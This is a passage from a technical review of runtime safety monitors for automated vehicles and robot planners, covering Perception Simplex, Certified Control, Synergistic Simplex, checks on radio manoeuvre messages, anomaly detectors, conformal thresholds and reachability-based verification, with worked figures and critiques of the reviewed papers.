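Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, reviewed four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control that had public investigation reports. In three, the system had not detected an object in its path: a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash cushion. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ignored the person. The researchers caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

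Their design extends the Simplex idea to perception by adding a second obstacle detector that uses only lidar and geometry. The detector finds sharp changes in slope between neighbouring laser points, which separate obstacles from the ground, and doesn't need to identify the obstacles. The monitor then checks whether each obstacle is in the planner's object list. If one is missing and the car could hit it before stopping, the monitor applies the brakes.

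Because the method is geometric, Bansal and colleagues could derive how tall an obstacle must be for the detector to be certain of finding it at a given distance. This leads to a maximum safe speed:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

where *a* is the car's braking deceleration, *L* the longest computing delay and *D* the distance available for stopping. The formula is the earlier stopping-distance equation solved for speed.

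In their simulation, the car could brake at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.01 seconds, and the safe speed was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. The stopping distance at that speed is 21 metres. This is much shorter than the lidar's 100-metre range because the guarantee had to cover obstacles 0.75 metres tall, and the gaps between laser beams widen with distance. With the 0.3-second delay and 6 m/s² of braking from the earlier motorway example, the safe speed would fall to 14.2 m/s. The car in that example travels at 25 m/s, so it would need a sensor with finer resolution.

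The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes that Waymo had recorded on real roads. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison found that the detector had located 7,402. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none of them. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or out of place, and in ten the detector had split one vehicle into several parts. This is a strong result, but it depends on the researchers' own judgement of those 163 cases.

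In 2,400 simulations, a car approached a stationary vehicle. When the vehicle was removed from the planner's object list and the car started below the safe speed, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the start.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it depends on the weather. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range by a factor of ten, which would leave 10 metres in their simulation and reduce the safe speed to about 12 m/s.

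*Perception Simplex* still relies on one declaration, the planned path, because it judges collision risk along that path. If the car departs from the path, the monitor could ignore an obstacle that the car is about to hit. A check that the car is following its planned path should therefore run alongside the monitor.

### Certified Control: asking the planner for evidence

A monitor with its own simple detector may brake too often. In *Certified Control*, Daniel Jackson and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere argued in 2020 that this problem is hard to avoid. They want a monitor to have three properties:

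- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough for engineers to prove correct.
- **Honest:** it intervenes only when the proposed action is unsafe.
- **Sound:** it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions.

They argue that a conventional monitor can't be sound, honest and simple enough to verify all at once. A monitor that never lets the car move is sound but not honest, and one that never intervenes is honest but not sound. Being both requires good perception, which is too complex to verify. A monitor that uses RSS distances can be both, but only by relying on the car's full perception system.

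Snow makes it hard to keep the monitor both simple and accurate. A lidar receives reflections from snowflakes, and software that filters them out makes the monitor harder to verify. A simpler monitor could brake whenever at least 10 percent of the laser points came from nearby objects, but it would miss a motorcycle that accounted for fewer. With a lower threshold, the monitor would detect the motorcycle but also brake for snow.

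Jackson and colleagues argue from examples and do not prove that such a monitor is impossible. Their solution is to have the planner's software do the difficult perception work and supply evidence that the monitor can check:

1. The lidar unit signs its readings, so that the monitor can detect any that are altered or invented.
2. The driving software filters out the snow, proposes to continue ahead and selects readings that show a clear path.
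3. It sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, the signed readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them.
4. The monitor checks the certificate against fixed conditions. If it passes, the car carries out the action. If not, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

The monitor approves driving straight ahead only if every reading comes from beyond the car's stopping distance and the readings span the lane with no large gaps. A reflection from 100 metres away shows that nothing blocked the laser beam before that point. The software can leave readings out, but omitting those from an obstacle creates a gap.

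The proof uses a row of laser points across the lane, with neighbouring points at most δ apart and the outermost points within δ of the edges. Any object wider than δ must then overlap at least one point. If the object were within the stopping distance, that point would be measured as too close and the certificate would fail. The same argument applies to height.

This satisfies the rule about loosening limits. The certificate leads the monitor to let the car proceed, but the monitor relies on the sensor readings, not on the planner's assertion that the road is clear.

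#### The snow and lane-line experiments

Jackson and colleagues tested the snow certificate on a one-tenth-scale car with a real lidar. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow. The software filtered out the confetti, and the monitor correctly accepted the certificate when there was enough space ahead. They then made the software wrongly filter out plastic cables that stood in for fallen branches. This left gaps in the readings, and the monitor rejected the certificate.

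The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that produced the certificate. The 2021 version of *Certified Control* reduced the monitor to 32 lines, partly by requiring that software to sort the readings first. The paper includes a hand proof that this code is correct and uses an automated solver to check the argument about gaps for rows of up to about 100 points.

The prototype did not include signatures. In timing tests of several methods, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a secret shared between the lidar and the monitor, and 506 milliseconds with RSA, a common public-key method. The readings would also need signed timestamps, or the monitor could accept old evidence of a clear road.

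The second certificate contains a camera image and two curves that represent the lane lines. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, then looks for matching bright lines or edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several lane-detection errors, each of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. On the model car, the researchers used misplaced tape to make the software report false lanes, and the monitor rejected all of them.

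However, the monitor also rejected a correct lane because one line had faded, and it failed when other cars hid the lines. The researchers do not report how often these failures happened, so the experiments give little evidence of how reliable the monitor is on ordinary roads. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 4.5 metres.

Sunlight on a concrete barrier can also resemble a lane line. A third certificate therefore adds lidar readings to show that the lines lie on the ground. When the researchers used a platform to raise one strip of tape off the ground, the monitor rejected it. But the driving software estimated where the ground was, and the monitor could not check that estimate.

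#### What a certificate can't establish

The certificate shows only that no object above a certain size is ahead. With the spacing used in the 2020 experiments, the monitor could rule out objects at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, which includes cars but not motorcycles. Thin horizontal objects, such as parking barriers, can fall between the rows of laser beams. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

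A path that is clear at one moment can be blocked a second later by a car cutting in. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding the RSS rules to certificates to handle crossing traffic, but the monitor would then need evidence of other vehicles' positions and speeds.

If a bug stops the driving software from producing a valid certificate, the monitor intervenes even when the action is safe. According to the 2021 version, this is a problem when interventions are themselves risky. For example, a missing certificate on an otherwise empty motorway could make the car brake in front of a lorry. The monitor therefore avoids unnecessary interventions only if the driving software reliably produces valid certificates.

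It is also unclear how many driving tasks suit this method. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes the method's usefulness for recognizing signs and objects as uncertain. A set of distance readings can show that a space is empty, but there is no equally simple proof that a neural network has interpreted a sign correctly.

A VLA doesn't naturally produce certificates, because it goes from images to a trajectory without listing its evidence. But a separate program could take the VLA's trajectory and select lidar readings that show the path is clear, since the monitor doesn't depend on which program assembles the certificate.

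### When the monitor can use the planner's lane detection

The opposite approach gives the monitor its own detector but lets it use some of the planner's output. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) does this by extending *Perception Simplex*, which does not use lane information and so can brake for a parked car in the next lane.

The new monitor uses the learned system's lane detection to choose its response to an obstacle that the planner has missed. The monitor brakes if the obstacle is in the car's lane, only releases the throttle if it is in an adjacent lane, and ignores it if it is further away.

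Engineers usually keep unverified information out of a safety monitor. The researchers allow it if it comes from a function independent of the one the monitor guards, meaning that neither function's output feeds into the other. Lane detection meets this condition for a monitor that guards against missed obstacles. An image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because one fault there could give wrong information to both the detector and the monitor.

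The guarantee covers cases in which obstacle detection is the only function that fails. In those cases the lane estimate is correct by assumption, so using it can't cause a collision. The two designs differ when lane detection fails too. Let *p* be the probability that a lane fault directly makes the car's action unsafe, *q* the probability that a missed obstacle does so if nothing stops it, and *r* the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. If both functions fail, the probability of an unsafe action is:

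| Design | Probability | If *p*, *q* and *r* are all 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | *p* + *q* − *pq* | 75% |
| *Synergistic Simplex* | *p* + *qr* − *pqr* | 62.5% |
| *Perception Simplex* | *p* | 50% |

The researchers tested the design in CARLA with TransFuser++, a learned driving model. To simulate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's actions on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present. They ran each test ten times.

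| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| *Perception Simplex* | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| *Synergistic Simplex* | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

None of the systems hit the obstacle in the next lane. *Perception Simplex* completed only one route, which supports Jackson and colleagues' argument that a simple, verifiable monitor tends to intervene needlessly. Lane information removed most of the needless stops, but three of the ten runs still ended early.

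When the monitor rejects an action, it can also report the missed obstacle to the planner and request a new plan. It uses the fallback only if the new plan also fails its check. TransFuser++ can't accept these reports, so the researchers tested this part separately in nuPlan, a simulator for planners. With a missed obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs, usually by changing lanes before it got close enough to trigger emergency braking. The researchers have not yet tested both directions of communication in one system.

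*Synergistic Simplex* breaks the rule against loosening limits, because the planner's lane estimate can reduce a braking command to a release of the throttle. Suppose the planner misses a stopped lorry and its lane estimate wrongly places the lorry in the next lane. *Perception Simplex* would brake, but *Synergistic Simplex* might not. The formal guarantee is unchanged, and Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues say the design introduces no new failure modes because lane errors were already outside that guarantee. However, their own formulas give a higher risk when both functions fail.

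Both functions may fail together more often than the word "independent" suggests, because the definition requires only that neither feeds the other. They can still share cameras or parts of a neural network. In the tests, TransFuser++ produced both the object detections and the lane estimates from the same sensor data. A designer could reduce the risk by making the car brake for any obstacle that the lidar places directly in its path, regardless of the lane estimate.

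### Manoeuvres announced by radio

Cars can also announce their plans by radio, so a monitor can receive declarations from vehicles it knows little about. Truthful announcements can be very useful. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, simulated motorway lane changes in which one car asks another to make room. When cars predicted each other's movements from current position and speed, 57 percent of the agreed lane changes succeeded in lighter traffic and 41 percent in heavier. When cars shared their plans, the figures rose to 85 and 79 percent. These figures are close to the best possible, because the simulation computed the shared plans with the same models that moved the vehicles.

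Even honest announcements go out of date. In the simulation, a car sent a new one when its plan changed significantly or a second had passed since the last. A car can travel 25 metres in that time. The manoeuvres could take up to eight seconds, long enough for the traffic to change. *When Cooperation Should End* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) added a message that lets a car cancel an agreed lane change when it no longer has a reason to make it. The other car then stops making room and confirms within 0.1 seconds. This halved the average time cars spent on lane changes that failed or were cancelled.

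A digital signature shows who sent a message, but not whether its contents are true. Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2022), in *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service*, examined a standard for manoeuvre messages from SAE, an engineering standards body, and identified 16 threats. They rated eight of them as high risk. At the time, the related security standards specified how to detect false position messages but not false manoeuvre messages. The researchers proposed several plausibility checks:

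- The announced lane exists on the map or in the camera image.
- The announced speed is reasonable for the speed limit and the surrounding traffic.
- No two vehicles in the plan would occupy the same place at the same time.
- The manoeuvre starts before it ends and lasts no more than about a minute.
- The car's own camera can see the vehicle that is supposed to be manoeuvring.
- The vehicle's size and movement match its ordinary position messages.

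Most of these checks need little computation, but they have exceptions, such as an ambulance that has good reason to exceed the speed limit. A camera also can't confirm that a vehicle is around a bend, where a radio message would be most useful. Monteuuis and colleagues did not measure how many false messages the checks would catch or how many true ones they would reject.

The rule about tightening limits applies to these messages too. If a car in the next lane announces that it will cut in, the monitored car can leave more space. If the other car announces that it will slow down to make room, the monitor should wait until its own sensors confirm this. In the simulated lane changes, the other car slowed at 2 m/s² for one second, so radar could be used to check for a drop of 2 m/s before the monitored car started to move across.

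Some researchers have proposed that cars exchange messages in ordinary language, but these are harder to check. In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) used language models to compare each message with the receiving car's own perception, other cars' messages and the sender's earlier ones. They tested this in 32 CARLA scenarios. The table shows the average driving score, where higher is better.

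| Messages | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Honest messages | 55.94 |
| No messages | 34.72 |
| False messages, no checks | 30.31 |
| False messages, with checks | 51.27 |

Without the checks, false messages made driving slightly worse than it was with no messages. With them, the cars kept most of the benefit of communication, even though the best F1 score for identifying false senders was only 0.67. The simulator waited for every model to respond before moving the cars, so the results don't show whether the checks would be fast enough on a real road.

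## Detecting abnormal behaviour that no rule describes

The checks described so far compare the car's behaviour with what an engineer specified or the planner declared. Engineers cannot write rules for situations that nobody has foreseen, so an anomaly detector works from examples instead. Engineers record normal driving, and the detector scores how far each new moment differs from that record. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that the engineers chose.

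### Why unusual is not the same as unsafe

An unusual scene can be harmless. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) flew a small drone over a cluttered floor and then added a keyboard, which the drone had never encountered. Their detector raised an alarm, although the keyboard was nowhere near the landing site. A car would meet many similar cases, such as a hot-air balloon over the motorway.

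A familiar scene can also be dangerous. If a planner runs an ordinary red light on a sunny day, the camera images look like thousands of others in the record. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) write in *VLA-FAIL* that an unfamiliar situation does not always make a robot fail, and that some robot failures come from erratic planning when nothing unusual is in view.

An anomaly score is still useful because learned planners tend to be less reliable in situations unlike their training data. Its usefulness therefore depends on how closely it tracks the planner's reliability, which depends on the signal the detector uses.

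### What three written hazards can catch

Before adding an anomaly detector, a designer should know how much a few written rules achieve. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for end-to-end driving models, which use one network to turn sensor data into a trajectory. The monitor checks for three hazards: a collision, a missed stop signal, and a car that has stalled in a dangerous place.

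Argus predicts the motion of the car and other road users for three seconds. It gradually enlarges their outlines over the prediction, up to 130 percent for the car and 200 percent for other vehicles, to allow for prediction errors. A predicted collision counts as a hazard only if it is not receding from one check to the next. When enough of the last five checks show a hazard, a rule-based fallback takes over and steers around obstacles where it can. The driving model regains control after 20 checks in a row without a hazard.

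In the CARLA simulator, Argus prevented 64 percent of violations across three driving models. It detected 94 percent of the situations that needed a takeover, and 64 percent of its takeovers were necessary. The share of short routes completed without a violation rose from 14–17 percent to 33–40 percent. With or without Argus, no model completed any of the 20 longer routes without a violation.

Argus improved models that drove poorly to begin with. One of them, UniAD, still had 4.9 collisions per kilometre on the short routes with Argus, down from 10.7. The fallback's speed formula uses a braking deceleration of 20 m/s², more than twice what the tyres in the earlier slip-road example could supply. Each check took about 0.37 seconds, nearly all of it spent building a map of the surroundings from camera images. On a real road, four checks would take about 1.5 seconds, half the period that Argus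 predicts.

Wang and colleagues say that the design does not cover sensor faults or control delays. An anomaly detector could help with these because it does not need a description of the fault.

### Camera images

SelfOracle is an early detector for self-driving cars, which Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) describe in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. It uses only the images from the front camera, so it works with any planner. It has four steps:

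1. Engineers record images of normal driving and train an autoencoder on them. This is a neural network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from the code. It learns to rebuild familiar kinds of images well and usually does worse on others.
2. A program compares each image with its rebuilt version, squares the difference at every pixel and colour channel, and takes the average. The result is the reconstruction error.
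3. The program fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. The engineers choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the program finds the error that the curve exceeds with that probability. In the paper's example, the curve has a shape parameter of 15, which puts the threshold for a 1 percent rate at about 1.7 times the average normal error.
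4. While the car drives, the program averages the last few errors, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm, and compares the average with the threshold.

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a simulator with three networks that steer from camera images. They trained the networks and SelfOracle in normal conditions, then added darkness, rain, snow and fog and recorded when the cars crashed or left the road. An alarm counted as a success only if it came more than four seconds beforehand. The table shows the results for a variational autoencoder, which had the highest detection rate at the 5 percent setting.

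| Chosen false-alarm rate | Crashes and road departures predicted (of 526) | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms in changed weather and light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 294 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent alongside the 77 percent, but the detailed results give 4.6 percent. In changed weather, only 28 percent of the alarms at this setting preceded a crash or road departure. The test also favoured the method, because the weather worsened gradually and the images looked unusual long before anything went wrong. Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why predictions made six seconds ahead were nearly as good as later ones.

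*DeepGuard* (2021) builds on the same reconstruction error. But in the more recent comparison of monitors on Alpamayo's plans, described earlier, SelfOracle missed most of the unsafe trajectories. Those trajectories came from a far more capable planner, whose mistakes do not necessarily occur on strange images. Reconstruction error measures how an image looks, so a large area of wet tarmac can affect it more than a small pedestrian.

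### Disagreement between models or plans

Another approach is to train several copies of a planner and measure how far their outputs differ. The outputs tend to be similar where the copies had plenty of training data and to differ elsewhere. A version that needs less computation generates several plans with one planner and measures their spread. Both methods still multiply the computation needed for a single plan, and both can raise a false alarm when more than one plan is reasonable. If half of the plans pass a parked van and the other half wait behind it, the spread is large even if every plan is safe.

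Comparing successive plans avoids the extra computation, because the planner produces them anyway. Seligmann and colleagues do this for robot arms. Their detector measures the average distance between the part of the previous plan that the robot has not yet carried out and the new plan at the same moments. It then divides this distance by the amount of movement in the plan, since a given difference matters more in slow, precise work.

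Changing a plan once is normal, so the detector smooths the score. Each smoothed score is one tenth of the new value plus nine tenths of the previous smoothed score. If successive plans keep disagreeing by the same amount, the score reaches 65 percent of that amount after ten plans, or one second in a car that replans every 0.1 seconds. A car would need to convert both plans to the same coordinates before comparing them, because models such as Alpamayo give positions relative to where the car was when the plan began.

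A planner that is consistently wrong produces no disagreement. Seligmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that confidently ignores its instructions or stops. Another example would be a car that consistently plans to drive into a lorry it has failed to detect.

### The planner's internal activations

A neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, may show that a scene is unfamiliar even when the trajectory looks smooth. The recent activation-based detectors for VLAs described here were all tested on robot arms, so their results don't show how well they would work in cars.

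The second detector in *VLA-FAIL* measures how far the activations in the last layer are from their average over the training data. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each number normally varies:

*s* = (*f* − *m*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*f* − *m*)

where *f* is the list of current activations, *m* their average in training and *C* their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. With a single activation that averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 scores (6/2)² = 9. The robots' models, like Alpamayo's action expert, start from random noise. Seligmann and colleagues therefore compute the activations from the same noise every time, so that only a change in the scene can change the score.

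The combined monitor raises an alarm if either the activations or the disagreement between plans exceeds its threshold. It added only 1 to 2 percent to the time needed for each plan. In simulation it was no more accurate than plan disagreement alone, though for one of the two robot models it raised alarms earlier. On real tasks it was more dependable than either signal alone, because each did poorly on some of them.

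Other detectors learn from failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on complete runs labelled only as successes or failures, without marking when each failure began. Training aims to make the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest in a successful one, and to make scores within a failed run higher after their sharpest rise than before it. The table shows results for OpenVLA, a robot model, in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for failures and successes, so guessing scores 50 percent.

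| Detector | Tasks used to train the detector | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.0% | 51.3% |
| Spread of repeated plans (ACE) | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| Earlier classifier trained on failures (SAFE-MLP) | 82.3% | 77.5% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 85.2% | 83.4% |

The Mahalanobis detector was little better than guessing on new tasks, a serious weakness in a method meant for the unforeseen. Seligmann and colleagues had better results with it, but on tasks for which they had fine-tuned the robot's model. Hide-and-Seek performed well, and on a real robot arm it reached 91 to 97 percent. However, Park and colleagues averaged their simulation results over thresholds that target a false-alarm rate of 15 to 25 percent on successful runs, which would be far too high for a car. Developers would also need recordings of failures, most of which would have to come from simulation.

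The monitor in *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) needs only successful runs. It uses a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, trained to estimate how much of a task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. If the average task takes 20 seconds, a robot should have 0.5 remaining after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates 0.8 at that point, the robot is 0.3 behind. The monitor raises an alarm when this lag passes a threshold. A randomly chosen failed run had a larger lag than a randomly chosen successful run about 78 percent of the time, both in simulation and on real robots.

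Car journeys have no standard duration, so a probe that tracked progress through a whole journey would flag traffic jams as failures. Individual manoeuvres are more regular. A probe could track progress through a lane change, using the planner's label to mark the start, and should pause while the car waits for a gap.

Predicting the type of failure would help a monitor choose a fallback. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a detector that predicts when a robot is about to fail and what type of failure it will be. *VLA-Scope* (2026) computes a score by adding contributions from features of the robot's actions, a summary of its activations and a category for how the situation differs from training, so an engineer can check which signal raised the score.

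All these methods require access to the planner's internals, which a supplier may not provide. They also depend on the component they monitor, so a fault that corrupts the planner's activations could corrupt the score too.

### The scene in words, with a fast and a slow stage

Some scenes contain only familiar objects but are abnormal because of what those objects mean in context. Examples include a lorry carrying unlit traffic lights and a billboard with a picture of a stop sign, both of which have confused real perception systems. A language model may recognize the problem but can take seconds to answer, so Sinha and colleagues split the work into two stages.

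The fast stage runs at every step. An object detector lists what is in view, and a small language model converts the list into an embedding, a series of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The monitor compares this embedding with stored ones from normal operation and raises an alarm if even the most similar ones are too different. The two models together took about 0.05 seconds on a computer small enough for a drone.

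The alarm starts the slow stage, in which a large language model receives a description of the scene and a list of possible responses. The model decides whether the vehicle should continue as normal or use a fallback, such as landing in a nearby field. In a test on written scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, chose a fallback for 89 percent of dangerous anomalies and 10 percent of harmless ones. Newer models would probably do better.

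#### Keeping the safe options open

The vehicle must keep its fallbacks available while it waits for the slow model's answer. The planner continuously maintains one normal plan, plus a recovery plan for each available fallback. The recovery plans are identical for the longest time the slow model may take, and then they branch. After an alarm, the vehicle can follow this shared part without yet knowing which fallback it will need.

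Suppose the motorway car is travelling at 25 m/s with a strange object 100 metres ahead, and its language model takes 3.1 seconds to answer, the average Sinha and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the car keeps its speed, it travels 77.5 metres before the answer arrives and then needs 59.6 metres to stop, so it hits the object. If it instead brakes gently at 3 m/s², starting 0.3 seconds after the alarm, it has travelled 66 metres and slowed to 16.6 m/s when the answer arrives. It can then brake at 6 m/s² after another 0.3-second delay and stop in about 25 metres, nine metres short of the object. If the object is harmless, the car has lost only a few seconds.

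In 500 simulated drone flights, this method always reached the fallback that the language model chose. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the delay succeeded in 23 percent of flights, and one that planned a fallback only after the verdict succeeded in 15 percent. Sinha and colleagues also prove that the vehicle will reach the chosen fallback, assuming an accurate model of the vehicle's motion and an upper limit on the language model's response time. A poor mobile connection could push the response time past that limit. The proof also doesn't cover whether the language model chose the right fallback.

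#### Results on driving scenes

Sinha and colleagues tested anomaly detectors on CARLA driving scenes modelled on documented failures. They did not let the detectors control the car.

| Detector | Input | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral embeddings (7 billion parameters) | Exact list of objects | 95% | 5% |
| MPNet embeddings (110 million) | Exact list of objects | 69% | 5% |
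| CLIP image embeddings | Camera image | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP, normal data from other routes only | Camera image | 99% | 57% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | Camera image | 89% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations of the car's object detector | 40% | 13% |

The best result depends on an exact list of objects from the simulator, which no real car has. Every anomaly in this set required intervention, so the test can't show whether the system would ignore harmless anomalies on the road.

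With CLIP, false alarms rose from 5 to 57 percent when the stored examples came only from routes that never passed an anomaly, because the detector treated small visual differences on a new route as anomalies. In a separate test on written scenes, accuracy depended more on the variety of the stored examples than on their number, so driving one new street is likely to help more than driving the same street many times.

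### Setting a threshold from normal scores

SelfOracle's threshold is reliable only if a gamma curve fits the errors well. Conformal prediction avoids assuming any particular curve and uses only the order of the scores. With *n* scores from normal driving and a target false-alarm rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

With 999 normal scores and a target of 1 percent, *k* = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. The designer sorts the scores and uses the 990th smallest as the threshold. If a new normal score comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the last ten places, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent.

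This is an average over possible sets of normal scores. For a particular set of 999 independent scores, the true rate is typically between 0.7 and 1.3 percent. A 1 percent target requires at least 99 scores, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the old and new scores would be equally likely in any order. Driving data can break this assumption in two ways:

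- **Consecutive frames are nearly identical.** At ten frames a second, 999 frames cover only 100 seconds, probably on one road in one kind of weather. They contain far less information than 999 separate journeys.
- **A new city changes the source of the scores.** Different road markings or buildings can raise every score, as the CLIP result shows. The bound of 1 percent then no longer applies.

The designer can correct for the repeated frames by keeping only the highest score from each journey. With 999 comparable normal journeys, the same calculation limits false alarms to 1 percent of journeys. Park and colleagues also calibrate on whole runs, but their threshold changes during a run. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because some of their tasks vary widely in length, as car journeys do. The designer needs fresh normal data from a new city before relying on the threshold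 there.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that produced random numbers would also meet the 1 percent target, and it would miss 99 percent of failures. Designers have to measure misses separately, on recorded or simulated failures.

### What a declared manoeuvre can add

Manoeuvre labels let the designer sort the normal data by manoeuvre and set a threshold for each one. Suppose the score is the car's sideways speed relative to its lane, and lane changes take up 5 percent of normal driving time. Lane keeping stays below 0.3 m/s, while a smooth five-second lane change peaks at about 1.3 m/s. If the designer pools all the data and sets the threshold to flag the highest 1 percent of scores, those scores come from lane changes and the threshold is about 1.2 m/s. A steering fault that makes the car drift at 0.5 m/s during lane keeping would not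 raise an alarm. With a separate threshold of 0.3 m/s for "keep lane", the monitor would detect the drift immediately.

Sorting also spreads the false alarms more evenly. With the pooled threshold, they would all occur during lane changes, taking up about a fifth of each one. However, each label needs enough normal data of its own. A car may swerve around debris so rarely that its developers have fewer than 99 examples of "evade", too few to set a 1 percent threshold for that label.

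A false "change lane left" label would trigger the looser threshold and could hide the drift, so the safety check still has to run alongside the detector.

A label adds little when the danger lies in the scene rather than in the car's motion. If the planner misses a lorry ahead, the car keeps moving exactly as it normally does in its lane, and sorting the motion by manoeuvre makes it look even more normal. Only a detector that analyses the scene itself could identify the problem.

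## Verifying the controller and the monitor

Nobody can prove that a detector trained on examples of normal driving will catch a particular fault. Engineers can prove more about the parts of a system that follow explicit rules. If a monitor's approval of a plan is to mean that the car will be safe, they have three things to prove:

- The controller follows an accepted plan closely enough.
- The fallback is safe from every state in which it may take over.
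- The monitor computes what its rule says, and does so in time.

### How closely the car follows its plan

The reachable sets that monitors use to predict other road users can also describe the car itself, covering every state it could be in under the disturbances the designers allow for. Engineers can use these sets to derive a **tracking bound**, the furthest the car can stray from its planned trajectory.

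A simplified example shows how such a proof works. Let *e* be the car's sideways distance from its plan in metres. Suppose the controller moves the car back towards the plan at 0.5*e* m/s, while wind, road slope and steering errors together push it away at up to 0.15 m/s. When *e* = 0.3 m, the controller moves the car back at 0.15 m/s, which cancels the strongest push. A car that starts within 0.3 m of its plan therefore stays within 0.3 m. A proof for a real car would also have to model the tyres and the steering delay.

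With this bound, the plan needs at least 0.3 metres of extra clearance on each side. The motorway car from earlier has 0.8 metres between its side and the lane line when centred, so its plan can go up to 0.5 metres off centre without any risk of the car crossing the line. The bound along the road will usually be larger than the bound across it, because at 25 m/s a delay of 0.012 seconds puts the car 0.3 metres behind its plan.

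The tracking bound also gives the execution check a threshold. If the car is more than 0.3 metres from its plan, at least one assumption in the proof has failed. For example, the wind may be stronger than the designers allowed for, or the steering may be damaged. The threshold must also account for measurement error. If the measured position can be wrong by 0.1 metres, setting the threshold at 0.4 metres avoids false alarms, but the car could be up to 0.5 metres from its plan before the alarm is raised.

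Suppose a steering fault pushes the car sideways at 0.44 m/s and the controller keeps correcting as before. In the simplified model, the car is 0.4 metres from its plan after 1.2 seconds and its side reaches the line after 4.8 seconds, so the check would leave more than three seconds to respond.

### Reachable sets on a model racing car

Engineers can calculate reachable sets in advance or while the car drives. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tests the second option on a one-tenth-scale racing car and in simulation. Twenty times a second, the monitor calculates rectangles that cover every position the car could reach within one second if it held the controller's proposed command. If any rectangle overlaps a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, a fallback takes over until the controller has proposed safe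 commands for 1.5 seconds.

The rectangles always cover more than the true reachable set. If none of them overlaps anything, the command is safe for that second, provided the model is right. An overlap may be a false alarm, so the program repeats the calculation with time steps half as long, which makes the rectangles fit more tightly. It starts with ten rectangles and keeps doubling the number until its 25 milliseconds are nearly used up.

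The researchers simulated three controllers at three speeds, with and without obstacles, and with different numbers of cars. They ran each setting five times, for one minute per run. The table shows the total number of runs that had a collision.

| Controller | Collisions without the monitor and fallback (of 60 runs) | Collisions with them (of 60 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 | 0 |
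| Neural network that steers from camera images | 41 | 12 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 | 10 |

The monitor and fallback clearly helped two of the controllers. The third did worse with them, although Musau and colleagues write that its collisions decreased. All ten of its collisions with the monitor and fallback came at the lowest speed with the smaller number of cars, where it had none on its own. The paper doesn't explain this, but the other cars may have hit the controlled car from behind, since they drive at 0.5 m/s while the fallback drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops near obstacles.

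The researchers did not verify the fallback and assumed that other cars would keep their speed and direction. They eliminated the remaining collisions by predicting further ahead, but the fallback then drove much more of the time.

A proof that allows for more uncertainty also restricts the car more. When the researchers allowed the car's physical parameters to vary by 20 percent, the neural network's share of the driving fell from 80 to 63 percent. With 45 percent variation, its share was 38 percent, and only 2 percent when the car also had to estimate its own position. An accurate model therefore helps keep the car moving as well as safe.

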